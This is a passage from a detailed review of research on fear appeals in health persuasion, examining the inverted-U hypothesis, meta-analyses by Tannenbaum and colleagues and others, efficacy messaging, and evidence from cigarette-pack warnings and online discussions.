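If the film had frightened smokers into avoiding the whole subject, they should have rejected both pieces of advice. A simpler explanation is that the film made the recommended X-ray frightening, rather than making the danger too frightening. In the strong film, a chest X-ray led to the discovery of cancer and then to an operation to remove a lung, while the milder version made no such connection. Leventhal and Watts thought viewers were more likely to be afraid of what an X-ray might lead to than defensive about the message.

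Smoking also differs from tetanus in what people must do to avoid the danger. Stuteville argued that fear works when a single act removes the danger, such as getting a free shot two blocks away, and fails against an entrenched habit. As evidence, he pointed out that Americans all but stopped eating tuna, which they could replace with other food, after two women died from a spoiled can in the early 1960s. Smokers had no such substitute, and cigarette shipments fell by only 2.4 percent in 1964, the year of the Surgeon General's report on smoking, then rose by 2.8 percent the next year.

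Insko, Arkoff and Insko made a similar distinction in 1965, between warnings that punish something people already do and warnings against something they might take up. Their strong message worked better than a mild one at persuading seventh graders never to start smoking. Stern doubted the distinction, because several experimenters had found that strong messages made existing smokers more determined to cut down. Habit may stop these smokers from cutting down, however frightened or determined they are.

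### One curve for every result

By 1970, the results conflicted. Fukada's table includes 29 experiments published by then. Stronger fear did better on at least one measure and worse on none in 12 of them, made no difference in 13, did worse in 2 and had mixed effects in 2.

The inverted U could explain the conflicting results. Experiments in which more fear helped persuasion would have tested levels on the rising side of the curve, while those in which it hurt would have tested levels on the falling side. Janis reasoned this way in the late 1960s, and Tannenbaum and colleagues cite Kenneth Higbee's 1969 review of the experiments as a source for the same model. Higbee also listed more ordinary possible explanations, such as differences in topics, media, participants and measures. Severin and Tankard were still teaching students the curve as an explanation ten years later.

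The teams had no common scale of fear, so the only evidence that a message was past the peak was that it had persuaded fewer people, which is the result the peak was supposed to explain. Even two messages that persuaded equally well fit the theory, if they lie at the same height on opposite sides of the peak. But this is unlikely to have happened in 13 experiments. More likely, many of them were too small to detect a difference, or the messages didn't differ much in the fear they caused. Stuteville mentions one study in which the experimenters could not get Air Force recruits to feel different amounts of fear about their teeth.

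Janis also allowed the peak to vary from case to case. In response to the tetanus results, he proposed that a specific, effective recommendation raises the level of fear at which persuasion peaks. According to Stern, Janis supported this by claiming that fear had increased acceptance only among students who received a specific plan. But in summarising their experiment, Leventhal, Singer and Jones reported that fear improved attitudes and intentions, without any such restriction, and that the level of fear had no effect on who got the shot.

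An experiment with three levels of fear can test for an inverted U without a common scale, and Severin and Tankard cite one from just after this period that did find one. In 1973, Krisher, Darley and Darley found that people in a moderate-fear group were more likely to get a mumps vaccination than those in a low-fear or high-fear group.

Janis proposed that the remedy decides whether strong fear helps or hurts. Chu tested this directly by varying both fear and the remedy in one experiment, telling children that the drug cured 90, 60 or 30 percent of cases. Stern credits him with confirming that strong fear makes people more defensive when the remedy is weak. But Fukada's table shows no condition in which stronger fear made the children less willing to take the drug.

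Stern's own experiment, from 1970, provided less support for the idea. He gave participants a mild or a frightening account of the dangers of loud white noise and offered them a painkiller, which he described as either 15 or 95 percent effective. Taking it meant going without food and drink for either one hour or ten. Participants were more willing to take the tablet when it sounded effective and when the fast was short, and the frightening account strengthened their intentions to take it. But low effectiveness or a long fast reduced their willingness no more at high fear than at low, and Stern found none of the denial he had predicted.

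## Meta-analyses of weaker and stronger messages

Many of the early experiments were too small to show whether a stronger message had helped, harmed or made no difference. Pooling their results partly solves this problem, because chance errors in separate experiments tend to cancel out. Since 1982 researchers have published about ten meta-analyses of fear appeals, and most found that stronger messages persuade more than weaker ones on average. Researchers have much less evidence on whether the strongest messages persuade more than moderate ones, which is where the predictions of the linear model and the inverted U differ.

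### The earlier meta-analyses

Stephen Sutton published one of the first meta-analyses in 1982. Boster and Mongeau followed in 1984, and Witte and Allen in 2000 with *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*. All three pooled experiments that gave some people a weaker message and others a stronger one. According to Shen and Dillard, they all found that persuasion rose in a straight line with fear.

The meta-analyses could not easily detect a threshold because, as Tannenbaum and colleagues point out, they included experiments with only two levels of fear. Boster and Mongeau tried to work around this, but relied on their own judgement of which messages were moderate.

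Witte and Allen also sorted messages into four groups by whether threat and efficacy were high or low, and found the most behaviour change after messages high in both. They found that fear appeals provoke defensive avoidance and reactance, which is the resentment people feel at attempts to push them into something. So Janis was right that frightening messages make some people defensive, but a message can still persuade more people than it puts off.

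Bigsby and Albarracín raise two problems with the four-way comparison. A message counted as high in efficacy if it said that the action works, that people can carry it out, or both, so Witte and Allen could not tell which of these mattered. They also used an ordinary analysis of variance instead of a meta-analytic one, which would have given more weight to more precise studies.

The early meta-analysts did not think they had confirmed any theory. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* quotes Boster and Mongeau's 1984 conclusion that "none of the fear appeal explanations are consistent with the available evidence." Mongeau later judged that little had changed.

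### What the average of 0.29 compares

Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 248 samples with 27,372 people, from 127 articles, and found an average effect of d = 0.29 (0.22 to 0.35). Where a study had several groups, they compared the group that got the most frightening message with a group that got no message. If there was no such group, they used one that got a neutral message, or failing that, a mild warning. If they had included the clinic's four-group test of its flu leaflet, they would have compared the strong leaflet's average of 56 with the 40 for no leaflet, and left out the moderate leaflet, which had the highest average at 65.

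The effects also vary widely around the average. About 85 percent of the variation between samples reflects real differences rather than chance. Calculated from the published figures, the standard deviation of the true effects is roughly 0.47. If these effects follow a bell curve, about a quarter are below zero, meaning that the more frightening message did worse than whatever it was compared with. For instance, Skilbeck, Tulips and Ley (1977) gave women dietary instructions with messages that varied in how frightening they were. Women who got the most frightening version followed the diet less, by about one standard deviation.

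Effects vary partly with the action the message recommends. Fear appeals for something people do once, such as getting vaccinated, had an average effect of 0.43, compared with 0.21 for something they must keep doing, such as exercising. This fits Stuteville's argument that fear works best when a single act removes the danger.

Messages that stressed only the severity of the danger had an average effect of 0.23, while those that also stressed susceptibility averaged 0.39. For behaviour alone, the interval for severity-only messages ran from −0.08 to 0.42, so it is not clear that they changed what people did. For messages that stressed both, it ran from 0.24 to 0.63. De Hoog and colleagues had predicted roughly this pattern.

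The audience may matter too. University students made up 145 of the 248 samples, and their average effect was 0.34. In the 45 samples from the general population, the average was 0.14, with a confidence interval that starts at zero. Tannenbaum and colleagues treat this as no difference because the intervals overlap, but a fear campaign aimed at the general public will probably have a smaller effect than the overall average of 0.29.

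### Moderate against high fear

To test the inverted U, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate fear in the 21 samples, from 11 articles, that had at least three levels. The high-fear groups did very slightly worse (d = −0.05, 95 percent interval −0.34 to 0.24). The linear model predicts a positive difference here and the inverted U a negative one. They write that, strictly speaking, they found support for neither. They suggest that depicted fear has a maximum effective level, after which its effect plateaus, and tell practitioners that going beyond moderate fear neither helps nor harms.

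The result does not justify advice that firm. If high fear outperforms the least frightening message, or no message, by the overall average of 0.29, the interval is consistent with three quite different curves.

| High minus moderate | Least frightening or none | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.34 (bottom of the interval) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.29 |
| −0.05 (the estimate) | 0 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| 0.24 (top of the interval) | 0 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

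At the bottom of the interval, moving from moderate to high fear loses more than half of what the moderate message gained, and the loss is slightly larger than the average effect of fear appeals. At the top, nearly all the gain comes from the step from moderate to high fear, so moderate fear alone would achieve almost nothing. These curves are only illustrations, because the average effect of 0.29 comes from all 248 samples and the other figures from 21 of them, but they show that the test excludes very little.

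High fear worked better than moderate fear in nine of the 21 samples, worse in ten and equally well in two. In an experiment by Beck and Davis (1978), people with a strong interest in the topic showed the inverted U. Compared with their attitudes after the least frightening message, their attitudes were about 1.5 standard deviations better after the moderate message and 1.0 better after the strong one. Among people with little interest in the topic, the moderate message did worst. Each group had fewer than 20 people, so either pattern could be partly due to chance.

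One sample has a surprisingly large influence on the average. Tannenbaum and colleagues calculate d = −2.58 for 59 previously vaccinated students in the Yale experiment on tetanus shots. If the outcome was whether a student got a shot, the odds of getting one would have to be about a hundred times lower in the high-fear group than in the moderate-fear group. That is hard to reconcile with the report by Leventhal, Singer and Jones that the level of fear did not affect who got a shot.

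The unweighted average of the 21 samples is −0.06. Without this sample, the other 20 average 0.06, with an interval from about −0.14 to 0.27. That would make a large average downturn unlikely, but a plateau, a small fall or a further rise would still be possible.

Tannenbaum used the same data in a 2015 dissertation and got an estimate of 0.02, with a much narrower interval, from −0.05 to 0.09. This would be strong evidence for a plateau if every experiment had measured the same true difference, as the calculation assumes. But by the published article's estimate, about 93 percent of the variation between these samples is real. The article's method lets the true difference vary between experiments, so its wider interval is the better guide.

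Tannenbaum and colleagues add that the strongest messages may not have frightened people any more than the moderate ones, and they recommend measuring fear over a wider range. *How Scary Are Threat Appeals* addresses the related concern that experimenters never use seriously frightening messages, and concludes that the straight line found in earlier meta-analyses is probably accurate. All these results compare different people, so they cannot show how persuasion changes as one person's fear rises and falls.

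### From "fear appeals work" to "more fear is better"

Most people who cite this meta-analysis cite the 0.29. That figure is a good reason to think that frightening messages usually persuade more than mild ones or no message, but it gives no reason to make a moderately frightening message more frightening. The researchers themselves have sometimes confused the two claims.

*Do Scare Tactics Work*, Tannenbaum's summary for a psychology convention, reported "a positive, linear effect of fear" from an earlier version of the data, with 278 samples. The abstract of Tannenbaum's dissertation lists higher levels of depicted fear among the factors that made messages more effective, although the dissertation's test found no difference between moderate and high levels. The abstract of the published article does not mention that test. Its conclusion recommends messages that depict "relatively high amounts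 of fear", and the word "relatively" is the only indication that the comparison was with mild messages or none.

Seven years later, Bigsby and Albarracín listed the article among those that had consistently found a linear relation between fear and persuasion. Albarracín co-wrote both papers, so unfamiliarity with the article can't explain the description. Most experiments have only two groups, and "linear" has become a common way of saying that the stronger message persuaded more.

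The claim that fear appeals never backfire needs similar care. The University of Illinois' *There is something to fear* (2015), a press release about the meta-analysis, quotes Albarracín as saying that there are "no identifiable circumstances under which they backfire." Tannenbaum and colleagues divided the samples by message, recommended action and audience, and no category had an average that was clearly below zero. The word "identifiable" is important because many individual samples were below zero, and nobody has found a category that reliably picks them out. A campaigner therefore can't rule out the same result for a new message.

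### Messages that mention death

Of the 248 samples, 89 received a message that used the word "death". Tannenbaum and colleagues used these to test predictions from terror management theory, the idea that reminders of death make people protect their self-esteem. If so, a message that mentions death should work better when it recommends something that raises self-esteem, such as getting fit, and worse when it asks people to give up something they take pride in, such as a tan or a daring style of driving.

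The averages fit this pattern. Messages that mentioned death and recommended something good for self-esteem had an average effect of 0.39. Those that mentioned death and asked people to give up a source of self-esteem averaged −0.11, the only negative average among the combinations Tannenbaum and colleagues report. Messages that asked people to give up a source of self-esteem without mentioning death averaged 0.48, though from only six samples.

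Shehryar and Hunt's (2005) study of drunk driving produced some of the worst results. Among people committed to drinking and driving, a message that mentioned death did worse than the comparison message by more than one standard deviation in two samples, though it did slightly better in another. The samples were small, with 25 to 45 people each.

The interval around −0.11 runs from −0.41 to 0.18, so it does not establish that such messages do worse than their comparisons. Tannenbaum and colleagues go further and conclude that mentioning death made no difference, because the intervals for the different combinations overlap. Greenland and colleagues list this inference as a common mistake, since two averages can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap.

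When researchers measured persuasion on the same day, messages that mentioned death had an average effect of 0.16 (0.04 to 0.27), compared with 0.34 (0.25 to 0.44) for messages that did not. These intervals overlap slightly, but the interval for the difference of 0.18 runs from about 0.03 to 0.33, which excludes zero. More than two weeks later, the average effect of messages that mentioned death was 0.35. Terror management theory predicts a pattern like this because it holds that people push thoughts of death away at first and respond more constructively later.

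This is still only a hint. Tannenbaum and colleagues report that regressions led them to the same conclusions as the overlapping intervals, and this many comparisons will produce some differences by chance. They also did not compare the same warning with and without the word. A message about drunk driving is more likely to mention death than one about flossing, and the topics differ in many other ways.

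An extinction warning can hardly avoid mentioning death. Most of its readers do not take pride in building advanced AI, so the negative average effect of mentioning death to people who take pride in the behavior would apply mainly to those who do.

### Whether fear needs efficacy

In Witte's model, a frightening message fails when people doubt they can do anything about the danger. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of 0.43 (0.31 to 0.55) for fear appeals with an efficacy statement and 0.21 (0.13 to 0.29) for those without. Efficacy statements seem to double the effect, but fear appeals without them still work on average.

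The 0.21 is an average across messages that said nothing about efficacy and messages that denied it. In some experiments, researchers varied threat and efficacy separately, so the results show the effect of the extra threat at each level of efficacy. The table gives five examples from the article's list of effect sizes, labelled by the recommended action.

| Recommended action | Effect of threat, low or no efficacy | Effect of threat, high efficacy |
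|---|---|---|
| Seeking help for bulimia | −0.60 | 1.40 |
| Using condoms | −0.19 | 0.76 |
| Quitting smoking | −0.01 | 0.81 |
| Examining one's breasts | −0.19 | 0.10 |
| Exercising | 1.42 | 1.22 |

In the first four, the threat helped when efficacy was high and had no effect or did harm when it was low, much as Witte predicts. The bulimia experiment told some people that asking for help would be easy and others that it would probably be pretty difficult. The exercise experiment and Chu's study of roundworm are exceptions. The low-efficacy message in the exercise experiment left efficacy out. The largest gain in the 21 comparisons between high and moderate fear (1.06) came from the children who heard that the drug cured only 30 percent of cases. Most of these samples are small. The bulimia figures come from 22 people each, so −0.60 could easily be a chance result.

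*Threatening communication* (2013), by Peters, Ruiter and Kok, is the main dissent from the favourable meta-analyses, and it centres on the interaction between threat and efficacy. The researchers looked for experiments that varied the two independently and measured behaviour, not just attitudes or intentions, and found six. Threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Bigsby and Albarracín give the effect size for this result as 0.31. From the same meta-analysis, they cite an effect on behaviour of 0.11 (p = 0.22) for fear appeals in general.

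Peters and colleagues were right to insist on behaviour as the outcome, and their design is the correct one for testing Witte's model, but they had too few studies for a precise estimate. Their p-value of 0.22 implies an interval from roughly −0.07 to 0.29. The result is therefore compatible with no effect on behaviour and also with the average effect that Tannenbaum and colleagues found, which is at the upper edge of that interval. A failure to change behaviour at low efficacy is also not evidence of a backfire.

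In 2022, Bigsby and Albarracín examined whether fear appeals work better when they say that the recommended action is effective (response efficacy) or that people can carry it out (self-efficacy). They pooled 158 comparisons of intentions or behaviour, with 19,736 people, and coded whether each message affirmed, denied or omitted each kind of efficacy. Fear appeals had an average effect of 0.35 when they said the action works and 0.18 when they did not mention whether it works. Telling people that they could carry it out made no detectable difference (0.29 with such a statement and 0.31 without). Messages that said the action does not work still averaged 0.23, although there were only 17 of them.

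They also analyzed 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information in a frightening message. Adding a statement that the recommended action works (response efficacy) raised persuasion by 0.73. Adding both that and a statement that people can take the action (self-efficacy) raised it by 0.81, which is not significantly more. They advise writers always to include response efficacy.

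This is sensible advice, but it doesn't mean that self-efficacy is unimportant. Only one of the 84 papers, Wurtele and Maddux's (1987) study of exercise, varied self-efficacy on its own. People may also have had few doubts that they could do most of the things recommended in these experiments, such as using a condom, while readers of an extinction warning are likely to have more doubts about their ability to act.

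One randomised test failed to show any benefit from efficacy information. In *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, Moussaoui, Claxton and Desrichard (2021) gave 230 people in Mexico and Chile one of three versions of a Red Cross course on healthy living. One version contained only the threat, and the other two added practical advice before or after it. Intentions to change did not differ significantly between the versions. But with about 75 people in each group, the study could easily have missed an improvement of 0.2, the difference Tannenbaum and colleagues found.

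### The dispute over using fear at all

Albarracín also co-wrote an unfavourable meta-analysis, eight years before the favourable one. *Nature, Decay, and Spiraling of the Effects of Fear-Inducing Arguments and HIV* (Earl and Albarracín, 2007) pooled 150 groups that took part in HIV prevention programmes and 34 control groups. It measured the change in condom use from before each programme to a first follow-up and to a later one. In programmes with frightening arguments, condom use had risen by 0.08 standard deviations at the first follow-up and 0.04 at the later one, compared with 0.51 and 0.77 in programmes without them.

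They also looked for an inverted U by counting how many of three types of frightening argument each programme used. Condom use rose more in programmes with little or no fear than in those with moderate or high fear, with no difference between moderate and high. When they multiplied the count by programme length to account for longer exposure, they found no consistent relation of any shape.

These results are weak evidence that fear is harmful. The frightening programmes did not leave people worse off than the control groups, whose condom use changed by 0.04 and −0.03. Frightening arguments were also not assigned at random. Organisers chose whether to use them, and may have used them on audiences who were harder to persuade. Earl and Albarracín adjusted for the programme's length and other content, but no adjustment can cover everything. Tannenbaum and colleagues found an average effect of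 0.37 in favour of fear in experiments on HIV and other sexually transmitted diseases, where comparison groups received a less frightening message or none. Those experiments are better evidence of what fear does than the comparisons between programmes.

Earl and Albarracín found that programmes that included HIV counselling and a test increased condom use by 0.66 at the first follow-up, compared with 0.13 for programmes that did not, while people's sense of being at risk fell. They suggest that a negative test relieves people's fear and makes them readier to listen to advice. This resembles the old drive model, in which people are persuaded by relief from fear, but counselling also teaches people things that might change their behaviour without any relief.

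The argument sharpened in 2018, when Kok, Peters and colleagues published *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, they hold that fear appeals are popular because people intuitively believe that scaring others will make them change, but that such appeals work only in very rare cases. Seven commentaries followed, including one by White and Albarracín. Moussaoui and colleagues write that opponents of fear appeals point to defensive reactions, while supporters point to the average effect of 0.29.

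The two sides are partly answering different questions. Tannenbaum and colleagues asked whether a frightening message beats a milder one or none, and it usually does, at least for attitudes and intentions. A health department also has to ask whether frightening people works better than spending the same time and money telling them what to do. In a study by Nabi, Roskos-Ewoldsen and Carpentier (2008), which Bigsby and Albarracín describe, men who thought they already knew a lot about the subject were more persuaded by a message about efficacy alone than by either a weak or a strong fear appeal. Women who thought so responded about equally to the fear and efficacy-only messages. People who already believe in the danger may gain little from hearing about it again.

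Tannenbaum and colleagues' test of moderate against high fear omits much of the newer evidence because their search ended in February 2015. For example, 42 of the 54 articles reviewed in *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* appeared between 2020 and 2024. That review found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions, and made people more likely to look for information and recommend vaccination to others.

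In *Words that trigger*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) pooled 35 samples with 10,658 people to study "threatening language" in health messages. They mean language that threatens the reader's freedom rather than the reader's life, as when a leaflet orders people to get vaccinated. A clinic can vary the two kinds of threat separately. It could describe the nineteen-year-old's death in full and then leave the decision to the student, or say only that flu is unpleasant and insist that everyone get the shot.

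## Whether the experiments were frightening enough

When experiments find no downturn, defenders of the inverted U usually reply that even the strongest messages were too mild to reach the level of fear at which persuasion starts to fall. Li and Dillard mention two possible reasons for this. Researchers may think it wrong to terrify participants, or they may be unable to do so with a leaflet or a film.

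The reason matters to campaigners. If no message can frighten people past the peak, the clinic can ignore the peak when it chooses a leaflet. If researchers could write such messages but have scruples about using them, a campaigner with fewer scruples could push people past it.

Li and Dillard cite *Humorous threat persuasion in advertising* (2013) as an example of the problem. Yoon and Tinkham tested three versions of a sunscreen ad, meant to cause low, medium and high fear of sunburn and skin cancer. The high-fear version persuaded people most, but reported fear did not exceed the midpoint of the scale in any group, so the experiment could not have shown what happens at high fear. Yoon and Tinkham mainly wanted to know whether humour helps a threatening ad, and had no particular reason to look for a threshold past which fear backfires.

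In *Fear Arousal, Prior Product Usage, and Persuasion*, Strong and D'Amico (1994) showed each of 292 women one of five sunscreen ads. The mildest warned of being unfashionable, and harsher ones warned of wrinkles, then skin cancer and death, and finally death and facial disfigurement. Average fear rose from 1.56 to 4.09 on a 7-point scale. Strong and D'Amico expected women who seldom used sunscreen to reject the harsher ads, but these women's average intention to use it rose at every step, from 1.69 to 2.58, 2.77, 2.79 and 4.18. Among women who already used sunscreen more often, all five ads worked about equally well.

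The largest gain came at the last step, so there is no sign of a peak nearby. Strong and D'Amico still conceded that a complete test would need a wider range of fear. Their print ad already threatened death and disfigurement, and it is hard to think what they could have added, which suggests the obstacle was practical rather than ethical.

Researchers can also reach higher levels of fear by studying people who were worried before they saw any message. Strong and D'Amico describe a 1991 study of AIDS by Van der Velde and Van der Pligt, in which more fear strengthened heterosexual participants' intentions to protect themselves. Among gay participants, who were already more concerned, more fear was counterproductive. Janis would have predicted this, since he thought persuasion would peak sooner in anxious people. However, the two groups differed in more than fear. The gay participants may, for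 instance, have known more about AIDS and already taken the precautions they were willing to take.

### Leaflets and hurricanes

In 2020 Dillard and Li questioned whether the experimental messages had been mild. Nobody had established that serious fear begins at the midpoint of the scale, so an average below it did not show that the messages were mild. They proposed comparing the averages with the fear that people report when they face real disasters.

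*How Scary Are Threat Appeals* draws on 80 sets of fear ratings from message experiments, covering 6,738 people, and 19 from studies of real events, covering 4,928 people. The messages concerned disease, drugs, the environment, road safety and crime. One, by Davis and Jansen, warned about chlamydia and recommended condoms and an annual test. The events included wars, criminal assaults, terrorist attacks, epidemics, earthquakes and hurricanes.

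Dillard and Li could compare such different things because researchers tend to measure fear in the same way. They ask people to rate how afraid they feel, for example from 1 (not at all fearful) to 7 (very fearful), without mentioning what caused it. Dillard and Li then converted the ratings to a common measure, Δ. Δ usually means a difference measured in standard deviations, in this case presumably between the average rating and the bottom of the scale. If the average rating for a leaflet was 4 on the 7-point scale, with a standard deviation of 1.4, Δ would be (4 − 1) / 1.4, or 2.14.

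The messages had an average Δ of 2.15 and the events 2.01, and the result was similar whatever the topic of the message or the type of event. Dillard and Li reason that wars and hurricanes cause extreme fear, so messages that cause as much fear must also be extreme. If persuasion fell at extreme fear, the experiments should have shown it, but they did not. Li and Dillard conclude that more frightening messages will probably continue to be more persuasive.

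This reply leaves defenders of the inverted U with the difficult task of saying how much fear would be enough, but it has several weaknesses.

Two averages can be equal without both being high. Li and Dillard infer that fear must have been extreme in the disaster studies because people lost lives and property. But not everyone in a hurricane's path is in equal danger, and people whose houses held up well may report only moderate fear. If there were enough of them, the disaster studies would have missed extreme fear too.

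People may also use the scale differently for a leaflet and a hurricane. A student who gives the flu leaflet a 6 may mean that it is very frightening for a leaflet. The scale doesn't refer to circumstances, which Dillard and Li treat as a reason to trust the comparison, but this leaves people free to choose their own standard. Asking the same people to rate both a leaflet and a disaster they had lived through would help show how much this matters.

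Timing may also distort the comparison. Shen and Dillard argue that a rating given just after a message mostly reflects the moment of greatest fear. They cite Rossiter and Thornton, who had one group rate the tension in road safety ads once, at the end, and another group rate it continuously. The single ratings correlated at 0.71 with the peaks of the continuous ones. If researchers question hurricane survivors weeks later, some survivors may report how they feel by then rather than how they felt during the storm, which would make the disaster ratings too low.

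If Δ is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, it can also be lower for a more frightening event. Suppose leaflet readers average 4 with a standard deviation of 1.4, as before, and hurricane survivors average 5 with a standard deviation of 2. The hurricane's Δ is then (5 − 1) / 2, or 2.0, slightly less than the leaflet's 2.14, even though survivors rated their fear one point higher. These Δs are almost exactly the two that Dillard and Li found. Survivors' ratings could easily vary more than readers' ratings, because one household loses its home and the next loses a fence, while every reader gets the same leaflet.

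Even if the messages were, on average, as frightening as hurricanes, a single experiment may not have covered the range needed to test for an inverted U. One team might compare a mild leaflet with a moderate one, and another might compare two terrifying ones. Both would contribute to the average of 2.15, but neither could reveal a peak. The pooled results of experiments with three or more levels of fear look more like a plateau than the continued rise Li and Dillard expect.

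A low average can also hide strong fear in some people. Li and Dillard write that nobody in Yoon and Tinkham's experiment was truly afraid, but a group average at or below the midpoint doesn't show this. If scores followed a bell curve with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.4, about 8 percent of people would score above 6. So many experiments that look mild on average probably included some very frightened people. Researchers could check whether those people were less persuaded, although people who frighten easily may differ from others in ways that also affect persuasion.

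Researchers need to measure fear to know whether an experiment was frightening enough, and many don't. Of the 13 road safety experiments pooled in the meta-analysis *The Impact of Threat Appeals on Fear Arousal and Driver Behavior*, only four measured fear, and they did so inconsistently. Threatening messages had a strong effect on fear in those four, but the meta-analysis found no reliable effect on driving in laboratory tests. More frightening messages might not have helped, since these had already frightened people without reliably changing how they drove.

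### When people can look away

Participants in an experiment usually have to read or watch the message. A student in the clinic's test reads the whole leaflet because someone has asked them to. In a waiting room, the same student could put it down after the first line about intensive care. Defensive avoidance is supposed to cause the downturn, but most experiments make it hard for people to ignore the message, which is the simplest way to avoid it.

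In the clinic's test, the mild leaflet raised students' average chance of getting a flu shot by 10 points and the strong one by 16. Suppose that 90 percent of students in the waiting room would read the mild leaflet but only 50 percent would read the strong one, and that a leaflet has no effect on students who don't read it. The mild leaflet would then raise the average by 9 points and the strong one by 8. The strong leaflet does better only if it has more than five readers for every eight that the mild one has. To find out which leaflet does better, the clinic would have to leave them in the waiting room and follow up everyone who was offered one, including those who threw it away.

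Volunteering for a study is a choice to pay attention, and it seems to affect how people respond to fear. Strong and D'Amico describe three studies by Horowitz in which more fear went with much more compliance among volunteers but had no relation to compliance among non-volunteers. They add that Boster and Mongeau's meta-analysis found the same difference across 20 studies. Experiments on volunteers may therefore exaggerate how well strong fear works on the public. However, even the non-volunteers did not comply less when they were more afraid.

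A frightening message may also attract readers. In 1960, Berkowitz and Cottingham found that a strong message about seat belts persuaded people who found the subject dull more than a weak one did, apparently because the drama made it more interesting. An experiment that requires students to read the message can't show whether a gruesome first page would attract more students than it repelled.

### Fear and jokes on Zhihu

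Online discussions let researchers observe people who are free to ignore a warning. In *Affect-inducing cues in risk messages*, Tongtong Li (2026; not the Li who worked with Dillard) studied 228 threads on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and reported an inverted U. The threads date from December 2022 and January 2023, when China was relaxing its COVID restrictions and users were worried about the new XBB variant.

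Li scored how frightening each opening post was by adding up the intensity of its fear words, adjusting for negations and modifiers such as "very". A post that told people not to worry but to stock up on cough medicine scored 0, while one that described repeated infections until the virus wiped out its host scored 31. Software then classified 12,894 comments on these posts as positive, negative or neutral. The share of negative comments rose with the fear score, then fell at very high scores.

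The evidence for the fall is thin. In Li's fitted equation, the share of negative comments peaks when the fear score is about 125 points above average, or roughly 150. The average score was 28, with a standard deviation of 54, and the higher-scoring of Li's two examples of high-fear posts reached only 106. Li acknowledges that few threads had very high scores. This kind of equation has to turn down somewhere, so a handful of long, alarming posts with unremarkable comments could produce the curve, even if negative comments only levelled off. Long posts are also likely to score higher, because they have room for more fear words.

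A solid inverted U in these data would still be weak evidence about persuasion, because Li measured the tone of comments and not whether anyone took precautions. People may have written anxious comments without doing anything else, or cheerful ones just after buying masks. Negative comments can also express anger or sadness that may be unrelated to the warning's advice.

Li interprets the drop in negative comments as a sign of fear control, and points to jokes under the most frightening posts. One user, who claimed not to depend on good looks for a living, wrote of spraying alcohol directly on their face. This could be a way of laughing off the danger. But in the drive model, a fall in fear rewards people for accepting advice, so calmer comments might equally mean that a post had worked. The share of negative comments was 5.7 percentage points lower on posts that told a personal story of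 infection than on other posts. Li found people replying to these stories with treatment tips and asking whether the writer was safe, so the calmer commenters were still engaged with the subject.

Li also suggests that earlier experiments missed the inverted U because their messages may have ranged only from low to moderate fear. Li cites *How Scary Are Threat Appeals* for this concern, but Dillard and Li raised it there to reject it.

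### Covered cigarette packs

Tobacco warnings provide better evidence about avoidance, because smokers who dislike the picture on a pack have to act to avoid seeing it. For *The Response of Smokers to Health Warnings on Packs*, researchers in the United Kingdom and Norway asked smokers about four ways of avoiding the warnings: refusing packs with certain pictures, covering the warning, putting the pack away, and moving the cigarettes to another container.

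In *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Pack–Hiding Behavior Among Smokers* (2022), Pierce, Kealey and colleagues repackaged cigarettes with graphic warnings for a randomised trial of 357 American smokers. The share who hid their packs at least some of the time rose from 41% to 57%, but the warnings had no effect on how much people smoked.

So strong warnings can cause avoidance outside the laboratory, as Janis expected, without making people smoke more. But Pierce and colleagues suggest that the smokers hid the picture because of other people's reactions, so they may have been embarrassed in front of friends rather than too frightened to think about cancer.

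An overlapping team had already published a three-month trial with daily smokers who were not ready to quit, *Effect of Graphic Warning Labels on Cigarette Packs on US Smokers’ Cognitions* (Strong, Pierce and colleagues, 2021). Graphic packs made smoking seem less appealing and led the smokers to think more about quitting, but they did not quit or cut down. The warnings also did not clearly make them more concerned about their health, so this trial may be another case in which a gruesome message caused little extra fear.

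*Managing Fear Responses*, a study of pictorial warnings, cites research in which smokers who avoided the warnings thought more often about the harms of smoking and more often decided against a cigarette. This doesn't show that hiding a pack helps anyone quit. A warning probably troubles some smokers more than others, and the troubled ones both cover the picture and smoke less. So a campaigner who sees people covering up a warning shouldn't conclude that it has failed.

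A French survey found something similar about embarrassment. *Plain packaging on tobacco products in France* reports that 17 percent of smokers in 2018 used a case or cover to hide the warnings. Among smokers who were embarrassed to take out their pack because of how it looked, 51 percent said its appearance motivated them to quit, compared with 22 percent of other smokers. These motivations are self-reported, and the American trials suggest caution about how many smokers would follow through.

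In the focus groups for *Positive and instructive anti-smoking messages speak to older smokers*, one participant compared pack warnings to Brussels sprouts, which people ignore because they aren't interested in them. The group thought photographs of cancerous lungs and mouths had the most impact of the pictures they saw, but didn't think any of the pictures would make them quit. This looks more like indifference than terror. If persuasion follows an inverted U as fear increases, indifferent people would be on the rising side, where a more frightening picture should help.

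How easily people can escape a warning may matter as much as how frightening it is. *Extending health messaging to the consumption experience* reports what smokers said about printing warnings on the cigarettes themselves. One teenager pointed out that you can hide a pack but not the cigarette you are smoking. Others planned to cover the words with a marker pen or switch to rolling tobacco. When the moderator said that rolling papers would have warnings too, some said they would consider quitting.

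## Fear that rises and falls within one person

Almost every study described so far records each person's fear as one number, usually a rating given after the message. Shen and Dillard argued in 2014 that such studies can test only one of the two claims called the "inverted U".

One claim is about differences between people. If it is true, students whom the flu leaflet leaves moderately afraid should be persuaded more than those it leaves slightly or very afraid. Shen and Dillard accept that the evidence is against this claim, since more frightened people are generally more persuaded.

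The other claim is about how one person's fear changes while reading the message. A student is calm at first, becomes afraid on reading about the death in intensive care, and calms down on learning that the shot is free. According to the drive model, this rise and fall persuades the student. Shen and Dillard knew of no study that had tested this properly.

If a graph of persuasion against fear falls at high levels of fear, too much fear persuades less, but a fall in a graph of one person's fear over time means only that the person has calmed down. Someone can therefore accept that fear rises and falls within a person and still think that the most frightening leaflet works best.

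### Three people with the same rating

Shen and Dillard imagine three people who rate their fear from 0 to 4 before a message, after the part about the danger, and after the part about what to do. One is frightened beforehand and calms down only after reading the advice. Another becomes frightened during the message and stays frightened. The third person's fear eases and then returns. All three people's fear peaks at 3.25. If researchers ask for a single rating afterwards and people report their peak, all three will give the same rating.

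The table adds a fourth person, whose fear rises and then falls. Apart from the peaks of 3.25, the numbers are illustrative.

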